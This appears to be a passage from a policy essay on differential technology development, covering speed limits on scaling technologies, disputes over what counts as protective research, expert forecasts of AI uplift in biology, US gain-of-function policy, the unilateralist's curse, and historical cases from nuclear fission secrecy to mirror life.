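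An attempt to speed up research in general can easily change the order of discoveries, as Clancy's opening scenario shows. A philanthropist makes academic science more productive, and biologists learn sooner how to build dangerous viruses. The best defence might have come from AI, but companies are developing AI mostly outside universities, so the philanthropist has brought the attack forward without speeding up the defence.

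### Speed limits while society learns

Some harms take years to appear however widely people use a technology, so faster adoption can expose more people before anyone notices. Suppose a harm shows up three years after a product goes on sale. If the number of users doubles every year, there will be eight times as many by then, and if it quadruples, 64 times as many. This weakens an argument that seems to favour speed, which is that people often find out what a technology does only by using it.

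*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a government should regulate a firm when people learn in both ways. The firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and it can't scale it back down. It cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success, and it may know things the government doesn't.

They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up by each date and changes as the government learns more. They prove that no other policy guarantees a better worst-case result, whatever extra knowledge the firm has. The cap stops the firm from going faster than the government would have gone by itself. The firm goes slower only if it has learned something worrying or wants to wait for more information, and society benefits from that caution too. They also prove that, if the number of possible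 technology levels is finite, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the government would never have reason to abandon halfway.

The cap can also take account of protective research. In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology become good over time, as researchers find vaccines or better safety methods, and assume that this is harder once the technology has spread widely. A slow start is then worth more, because by slowing the technology the government would give protective research time to catch up while the problem is still small.

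The model has only one firm and one government, so it leaves out foreign rivals who ignore the cap. It suits technologies that do more harm as more people use them. But a method for making a virus more contagious is dangerous as soon as one person has it, so limiting how fast the method spreads would come too late.

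## Telling protective research from dangerous research in advance

Changing the order of discoveries requires judging which ones are dangerous, but speeding up all research does not. A funder who wants the universal vaccine to come before the contagion method, or a government that pauses experiments, has to tell protective proposals from dangerous ones while both are still plans.

The funder has to know what a technology does and also predict who will use it, how rivals will respond and what other uses people will later find for it. Sandberg tells how Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, was asked whether his gun would make war more terrible and answered that it would make war impossible. Maxim understood what his gun could do but failed to predict how armies would respond to it.

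Later uses are just as easy to miss. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors, whose job was to spot research with military uses, let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

### Five disputed technologies

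Nielsen doubts that "protective" is a well-defined category, because a technology that one person considers defensive often looks offensive to another. When he discussed examples with well-informed people, many denied that there was any ambiguity, but some told him that a technology was obviously defensive and others that the same technology was obviously offensive.

One of Nielsen's examples is a second-strike force, a set of nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and hit back. It looks offensive because it can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter other countries from using nuclear weapons, which makes it look defensive too. He thinks whether it is offensive or defensive may depend on the owner's institutions, military doctrine and relations with its rivals, and on how easily the owner could use the same weapons to strike first. Most of these factors can't be determined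 by inspecting the weapons.

Research that seems purely defensive may be dangerous. Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme was meant to protect the United States from long-range missiles, but many analysts argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more able, and more likely, to attack first. The Soviet Union might also have done something rash before the shield was ready. Even a shield that didn't work could provoke such a reaction, as long as the other side feared that it might work.

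Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine, might strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with very powerful AI. They might also let companies, governments or hackers influence or even control their users. Nielsen expects the balance between these benefits and risks to depend on who owns the devices, how secure they are and whether open-source versions exist. If so, a funder shouldn't classify all brain-computer interfaces together, and could back a secure design without backing the others. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, similarly argues that names such as "synthetic biology" and "nanotechnology" cover so many different activities that arguments about the name obscure the actual risks.

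Nielsen considers vaccines clearly protective on balance, and he is surely right, but even vaccines can help an attacker. A government could withhold one from a group it wanted to harm, or vaccinate its own people before releasing a disease. Invaders have reportedly spread smallpox among native populations on purpose, relying on their own immunity. A vaccine helps an attacker only while the victims don't have it, so the remedy is to distribute it widely.

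The last example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its supporters hope it could limit the damage from global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock warns that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a large part of the world. Parson adds that people who expect a cheap fix may do less to cut emissions. Nielsen presents Bostrom as treating geoengineering as obviously offensive, but in the passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advised against only those forms that would let random individuals drastically change the climate on their own.

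Opinions about the same technology also change over time. Bostrom put superintelligence on his 2002 list partly because it would speed up work on defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that it could speed up work on the weapons even more. He suspects people's classifications depend on which danger they hear most about, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now. His own view has since moved partway back towards Bostrom's, and he now finds it plausible that using superintelligence for protective work will be essential. Bostrom also valued surveillance because it would make rules easier to enforce, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless someone finds a way to guarantee it is beneficial.

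Some of these examples are more serious problems for the idea than others. The disputes over vaccines and geoengineering shrink considerably once the specific vaccine policy or kind of geoengineering is named. The two nuclear examples are harder to resolve, because even a complete description of the hardware would leave out what the rival will do.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Waiting to see what a technology does might improve predictions, but by then it may be too late to act. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. Nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and by the time they are plain, the technology is often so embedded in society and the economy that it is hard to control. Parson explains that firms and users come to depend on a technology and then defend it.

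Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are an example of a protective technology with a danger that was unknown when it was developed. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. Around 1930 American chemists developed CFCs, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. A funder at the time would have called them a substitute technology, which was correct given the dangers then known. Nielsen counts the switch as a success for the market, since the people at risk were the ones buying the refrigerators.

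In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy a great many molecules of ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs reach the stratosphere because they are so stable, and that stability also made them safe in a kitchen. More careful review in 1930 would hardly have helped, since as late as 1973 James Lovelock, who had been measuring CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

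By then manufacturers were also putting CFCs in spray cans and foam, and many of them resisted controls. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper and more than half a century after the chemicals came into use. (Many of the replacements turned out to be a problem too. Hydrofluorocarbons spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down.)

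So control was late and difficult, but not impossible. Parson thinks the extreme version of the dilemma is plainly false, since rich countries have brought many technological risks under control. He finds control hardest when a technology causes harm in a way nobody knew about, as CFCs did, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is poorly defined. Control is easier when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, because new inventions still obey the same chemistry and biology as old ones. It is also easier when the danger comes from research itself, because governments fund much of the research and the scientists tend to know one another.

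By this standard, the method for making a virus more contagious is one of the more manageable cases. People already understand how contagion does harm, and the danger starts in a laboratory that probably depends on grants. However, Parson warns that when experts can barely estimate a risk, a good record may be luck.

According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Collingridge looked for ways to keep technologies controllable rather than relying on better prediction. A funder could follow his advice by preferring protection that people can withdraw if it goes wrong, such as an ordinary vaccine for wild animals rather than one carried by a self-spreading virus.

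### Clear cases and second thoughts

Some cases are clear enough to act on. Sandberg's examples are solar power, which is roughly good, and a new long-lived environmental poison, which is roughly bad. He thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, as cars did, because people can observe its effects along the way.

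Nielsen agrees that the effects of current technologies are often reasonably clear, and gives flame-retardant building materials as an example of obvious protection. But asbestos was a fireproof building material, and later in the same essay Nielsen lists it among the supposed miracles that people adopted with too little oversight.

Another reply is that funders can change their minds. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people from different backgrounds, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. Parson wants regulators to be able to tighten or loosen controls as they learn more. Such revision works well for a programme that has to apply for money every year, but does little about a method that is already public.

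A funder may also need much less than a complete verdict on each technology. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their work on differential technology development, discusses reducing specific risks across a set of technologies. Sandberg observes that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often disagree less about what would make it safer. Two people who disagree about genetic engineering could both support better screening of DNA orders. Focusing on specific risks is probably the best answer to Nielsen, though it would not have stopped CFCs, which did reduce the specific risk their inventors had in mind.

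In *Draft for comment*, an essay on safety and progress, Jason Crawford suggests protecting against broad classes of danger, including ones nobody has foreseen. Nobody guessed at first that X-rays could be harmful, but a cure for cancer would guard against any new cause of cancer. Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs would similarly guard against new viruses. A funder would then have less need to predict dangers, but would still have to check that the protection itself is safe. Some AI safety research, for example, has plausibly made AI more powerful.

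### How often a funder has to be right

The earlier example had five unprotected years and a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, which gave a risk of 9.5 percent. Suppose a funder in that example backs a project that looks protective. If the project is protective, protection arrives three years sooner and the risk falls to 3.9 percent. If it leads to the dangerous discovery, that discovery arrives three years sooner, so the unprotected period lasts eight years and the risk rises to 14.8 percent.

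If a correct award lowers the risk by *G* and a mistaken one raises it by *L*, awards reduce risk on average when the share of them that are correct is greater than

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

Here the required share is just under half. This figure counts only awards that bring one of the two discoveries forward, since other awards don't change the risk. It also ignores every benefit and harm except the catastrophe. The required share depends heavily on what each kind of award achieves.

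| Effect of a correct award | Effect of a mistaken award | Share that must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Protection three years sooner | Dangerous discovery one year sooner | 24% |
| Protection three years sooner | Dangerous discovery three years sooner | 49% |
| Protection one year sooner | Dangerous discovery three years sooner | 74% |
| Protection three years sooner | A second danger, with the same hazard rate, for 20 years | 84% |

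The third row could easily apply to vaccines, because money can speed up research more than it can speed up long trials. The last row is closer to the case of CFCs, where the mistake created a danger nobody was preparing for.

These figures refer to funded projects. A funder who judges proposals well can still back many dangerous projects if most of the proposals are dangerous. Suppose a funder receives 20 protective proposals and 80 dangerous ones, and judges 80 percent of each kind correctly. It will back 16 protective projects and 16 dangerous ones. Few vaccine programmes would attract such a high share of dangerous proposals, but a programme for brain-computer interfaces or military AI might.

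A funder can do much better by not funding doubtful cases. In the third row, if the funder is right 90 percent of the time in clear cases and 50 percent of the time in doubtful ones, an award lowers the risk by an average of 1.1 percentage points in a clear case but raises it by 1.7 in a doubtful one. Nielsen's objection about disputed technologies therefore applies less strongly to a funder who can ignore them than to a government that has to decide whether to allow them.

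### How well experts predict misuse

There is little direct evidence on how often such judgements are correct. The best recent study measures whether experts agree. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess four real projects from a student competition. One project used insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria, and somebody might adapt the method to spread a harmful virus instead.

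Between 8 and 11 experts reviewed each project and rated its risk of misuse from 1 to 5. On two projects, their ratings covered four of the five possible scores. On average, two experts assessing the same project agreed on whether to recommend only five of eight possible precautions, and they would have agreed on four by tossing coins. The experts disagreed with one another about as much as the students did. The experts' estimates of the share of synthetic biology research that could be misused in a seriously harmful way ranged from 3 to 100 percent.

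Two of the eight experts who considered whether to stop the insect project wanted to stop it. American rules require at least five people on a review committee. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all experts share the objectors' view, a committee of five chosen at random has a 24 percent chance of including no one who holds it. For a project to make psilocybin, a hallucinogenic drug, in bacteria, where one expert in eight objected, the chance is 51 percent. Similar projects could therefore get different decisions at different universities by chance.

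The study probably overstates how much experts usually disagree, because Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects, and the reviewers worked alone and couldn't ask the project teams questions. But borderline projects are the ones that most need an expert, and we can't tell from the study which reviewers were right.

Some forecasts about AI and biology can be checked against results. Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial.

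| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions, although there were only 17 of them. The forecasters as a whole expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. The people who saw the results then made noticeably more similar forecasts about biological risk, which gives some support for revising classifications as evidence comes in.

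In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. One model had already done so by April 2025. So forecasters underestimated how soon models would score highly on tests, but overestimated how much the models of that time would help in practice.

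The type of task also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI did significantly better than novices without it on nearly all the computer-based biology tasks, and beat experts on several. A regulator would have called the models dangerous from this study alone but might have called them harmless from the laboratory trial alone. Later models are also much stronger than the ones in the trial. All this evidence concerns what AI models help people do, so it bears only indirectly on research proposals, but it gives little reason to trust a confident prediction from a single kind of expert.

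### A classification in use

American biologists must now make these predictions if they want federal money. Under a policy issued in July, the United States Government (2026) will not fund research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, which include making a pathogen more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, an independent board reviews it first. Cobb (2026) notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. A list is easier to apply, but judging research by its consequences can also catch dangers that no list includes, provided somebody foresees them.

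Scientists must state in writing whether their own proposal meets the definition, and keep checking as the work goes on. If a project unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is safe. These rules provide ways to correct the first judgement, but they leave that judgement to the person who wants the grant.

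The pauses that came before the policy show how restrictions on dangerous research can also stop protective research. A 2025 executive order suspended funding for research that might be dangerous. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and other diseases, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants for research to find new drug and vaccine targets. Such work can easily resemble dangerous research, since one way to learn how a drug works is to study bacteria that resist it.

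Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had tried to separate the dangerous projects from the rest. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency called this inappropriate and said that its principal deputy director had ordered staff to submit the full list. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the flagged projects were still paused in July 2026 and would stay paused until the agency wrote its detailed rules.

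Temporarily pausing all doubtful research is defensible if it can be sorted quickly. But in the earlier example, delaying the protective work by a year raises the risk from 9.5 to 11.3 percent. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objects that the new definitions are still so broad that they will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The policy does allow the development of essential medical products, and reviewers are supposed to weigh a project's contribution to treatments and vaccines. But much of the tuberculosis research was at an earlier stage, when it is harder to show that the work will lead to a product.

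Another gap in the policy is that it doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals are involved. Review starts when somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. By then the design may already be public, and people who don't need a federal grant can use it.

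## Delaying or withholding dangerous findings

Scientists who expect a finding to be dangerous can postpone the experiment, or do it and withhold some of the results. Funders and governments can sometimes require either. Delay lowers the risk if protection improves in the meantime, unless another laboratory publishes the same finding first.

How long an agreement delays a finding depends on how many laboratories join it. Suppose ten laboratories are seeking the same finding. Each would take five years on average and has the same chance of succeeding in any given month.

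| Laboratories that agree to hold back | Average time until somebody publishes |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Five | 1 year |
| Eight | 2.5 years |
| Nine | 5 years |
| All ten | As long as the agreement lasts |

The first five groups to join delay the discovery by a total of six months, while the ninth alone adds two and a half years. The tenth has the strongest reason to stay out, because if every rival holds back, it is sure to get the credit for being first.

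### The unilateralist's curse

Even if no laboratory cared about credit, one might still publish a dangerous finding, as in the earlier example of fifty well-meaning laboratories. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each laboratory estimates the net benefit of publication, with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The finding therefore stays unpublished only if even the most optimistic laboratory decides against publishing. The more laboratories there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the true value.

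Suppose publishing a finding would do harm of size 1, and a laboratory's typical error in estimating that harm (one standard deviation) is also 1. A single laboratory would publish by mistake 16 percent of the time. With five laboratories, at least one would publish 58 percent of the time, and with twenty, 97 percent.

The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Wanting credit for being first makes the problem worse. If that credit were worth an extra 0.5 to each of the five laboratories, the chance that at least one would publish would rise from 58 to 84 percent.

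Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to vote. If the five laboratories voted and followed the result, they would publish the harmful finding only 3 percent of the time. Laboratories that can't talk to one another can each consider whether they would still favour publishing if they knew that all the others had decided against it. In one version of the model with four laboratories, each should publish only if it estimates the benefit at 1 or more. A finding that would do harm of size 1 is then published 9 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, and one that would do good of size 1 is still published 94 percent of the time.

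*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, objects that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, because it doesn't affect agents who allow for it. That is right in theory, but in practice a laboratory would need a good estimate of how many others could publish, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the calculation.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes the more serious objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most other people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues had partly conceded this objection, but they reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned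 out well and forget the others. They add that the curse may have done some good when scholars were too deferential, but that science now rewards originality and priority and has little deference left to correct.

The last part of that reply is persuasive when applied to dangerous findings, because nobody can take back a published method, whereas people can answer a mistaken pamphlet with another.

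The curse also works in reverse. If a pause needs every laboratory to take part, the laboratory least convinced of its value can prevent it by refusing.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea to control how people used it, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting money. They also thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

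News of the discovery of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939 and made the question of whether to publish urgent. By mid-March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases about two neutrons, perhaps just enough to keep a chain reaction going. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

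On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris with a proposal for keeping new findings from Germany. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would certify who had been first but delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

The attempt to withhold the findings nearly succeeded. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

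Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If others published first, the team might be eclipsed and have trouble raising money for power research. The French also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. Fermi, whose name might have persuaded them, had written to Joliot in February about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy.

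An American news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French team's discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that one group had sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. In either version, the French thought the Americans were publishing while asking them to wait.

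On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and German scientists sent theirs two letters. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. But German chemists had discovered fission, so German scientists would probably have soon recognised the possibility of a chain reaction without the French paper.

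Szilard's second attempt to keep fission research secret went better. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In America, Szilard withheld his own paper in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. When he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually took Szilard's side.

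German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing that measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany never committed itself to a bomb on anything like the American scale, so a working reactor might not have led to one.

Despite the voluntary silence, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium in June 1940, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. After protests from as far away as Britain, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee before printing them. He expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission,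 without any help from the government.

Much like Szilard's scheme, Breit's protected physicists' priority, but it no longer depended on Joliot, and German troops were by then overrunning France. It needed only a few editors to agree, instead of every physicist. Szilard had also wanted to pay extra to young physicists who withheld their results, since they had not yet established their reputations, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing.

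Nobody developed a defence against nuclear weapons during the delay. The delay helped keep useful results from Germany while the Americans kept using them, so it affected who would get the bomb first. Some physicists regarded that as protection. Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a bomb might be possible and vowed to tell no one. Bostrom and co-authors write that when war came, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and that this set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

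### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a way of avoiding the unilateralist's curse, because the people who could have acted alone decided together.

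Competition for priority did little to undermine the pause. Everyone stopped at once, and for only seven months, so no one gained much of a lead over rivals. Few laboratories could do the work yet. Several of the biologists who called for the pause were leaders in the field, and colleagues had less reason to suspect their motives than the French had to suspect Szilard's.

Protective measures advanced during the delay because scientists could work them out at a conference. The scientists matched the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each type of experiment, and recommended using organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. The pause would have been too short to develop a new vaccine if one had been needed.

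James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, soon regretted it and argued at Asilomar for lifting the restrictions. The feared epidemics never came, which could mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. The agency relaxed its rules considerably in the following years. Recombinant DNA technology was also protective in itself, because it led to a safer hepatitis B vaccine, which American regulators approved in 1986. A seven-month delay would have had little effect on that benefit, but a ten-year ban would have greatly reduced it.

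In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the current rules with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work.

### Influenza research since 2011

In late 2011 it emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Both teams had already submitted papers to leading journals. In December an American advisory board recommended that they publish their general findings but leave out the details that would help others repeat the work.

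This would have preserved the teams' credit, as Szilard's scheme would have for the physicists. But nobody found a practical way to give the details only to the people who needed them, and in March 2012 the board changed its mind. It approved Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both were published in full by the end of June. The attempt to withhold the details started after the teams had finished the experiments, and it delayed publication by only a few months.

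Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it ended the month before the American government published new rules. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, call those rules a direct response to the controversy and report that some advocates of tougher oversight were unhappy with them. So the halt gave officials time to write rules, but it wasn't conditional on any vaccine or drug, and no universal flu vaccine became available while it lasted.

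Supporters of the experiments considered them protective. Anthony Fauci, then head of the American institute that funds research on infectious diseases, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory, and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments, and that such work can't predict the next pandemic, which turned out to be caused by a coronavirus. One coronavirus pandemic doesn't show that the flu work was useless against flu. But his first point is strong, because the whole defence of the work was that its benefits outweighed its risks.

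American policy has changed repeatedly since then. In 2014 the government stopped funding experiments of this kind on flu and two coronaviruses. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and introduced a system for reviewing such experiments, after what Klotz and Koblentz describe as six years of debate. A broader policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House issued an executive order the day before, requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

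The replacement policy took more than fourteen months. Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadlines had passed and that the National Institutes of Health still seemed to be funding risky virology. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026. Federal agencies had until mid-November to issue the detailed rules that the suspended projects are waiting for.

Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and says it would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy also gives scientists less incentive to break the rules, because those who do can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, which is a large loss compared with the benefit of one famous paper.

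That threat has little effect on a company or foreign laboratory that takes no American money. The United States Government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research by American organisations, and in November the law firm Jones Day (2026) still listed that legislation as outstanding. Universities that receive federal funds must at least report any such research they do with non-federal money.

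The two sides still disagree about whether the research protects anyone. At the signing of the 2025 order, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said that "the conduct of this research does not protect us from pandemics". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the chief strategy officer of the microbiologists' society, which has objected to the new definitions, said he would rather invest in safer facilities and training. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out to be anything from too permissive to too restrictive.

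Both sides may be right about different experiments. It is hard to show that making a virus more contagious has protective value, but the protective value of the suspended tuberculosis research is much clearer, so a long pause there would sacrifice more protection.

### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use just one. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, as might many of the predators and enzymes that limit ordinary bacteria.

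In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that several of them had once had this as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. The scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026) estimates ten to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND.

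Scientists warned against making mirror cells before anyone had a result to withhold, which made the goal much easier to give up. A biologist who stops now loses only a chance at future credit, and those who wrote the warning gained some credit for it. The temptation to continue will grow as the goal gets closer, since the first laboratory to make a mirror cell would still become famous.

Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises another RAND study, which lists reasons why somebody might create mirror life anyway. They might reject the scientific case that it is dangerous, believe they could control the risk, or want a weapon. The first two reasons are examples of the unilateralist's curse, in which the laboratory most optimistic about the risk decides for everyone.

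The RAND researchers think defence may become impossible once the first mirror organism exists, and they expect few reliable warning signs before then. They therefore want governments to act beforehand, starting with an understanding between the United States and China. Unlike Szilard, they reject secrecy, because the materials and skills are available around the world and secrecy would make rivals suspicious. Openness seems sensible while the technology is so far off, because the warning gives little practical help to anyone who wants to build a mirror organism.

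The protective discovery that would end this delay may never come. The scientists asked that nobody make mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that the bacteria would be safe, so the delay has no end date and is closer to a ban. It has to hold for as long as people can build a mirror cell.

The danger of mirror bacteria is uncertain, since nobody has ever observed one. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have pointed out that its reversed structure might help it escape the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

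Synthetic biologist John Glass says nearly everyone agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Part of the difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. Mirror molecules that aren't alive could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Most of the scientists who oppose mirror organisms want research on these molecules to continue, but some of that research also brings scientists closer to creating a mirror cell.

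The American policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on that policy, no government had yet passed a law against the research, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

### Whether leaky bans are worth having

Bostrom argued against relying on bans because he thought people would probably evade any ban on a profitable technology. Nielsen compares an imperfect ban to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

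Who is right depends mainly on how long the ban has to last. Suppose that without a ban there is a 30 percent chance each year that somebody develops a dangerous technology, and that an imperfect ban cuts this to 5 percent. If protection will be ready in ten years, the chance that nobody develops the technology before then is 60 percent with the ban and 3 percent without it. If protection never comes, the chance that the same ban prevents the technology for a century is less than 1 percent. Bostrom's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against one that only has to last until a protective discovery is made.

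Secrets can also last longer than the objection suggests. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Then, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was undemocratic. By then, the secret had lasted more than 25 years.

None of the four cases is a good test of Bostrom's claim about profitable technologies, because no companies were already competing to sell a product. The French hopes for nuclear power come closest, and they helped to defeat Szilard's first scheme. Genentech, one of the first companies to build a business on recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, after biologists had ended their pause on it.

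Nielsen's better example is ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. He thinks a rival could eventually copy the machines, but that it might take well over a decade. So governments can hold back a very profitable technology for years if one company controls an essential step. But they have kept it from only one country while other customers kept buying, which is much easier than keeping it from everyone.

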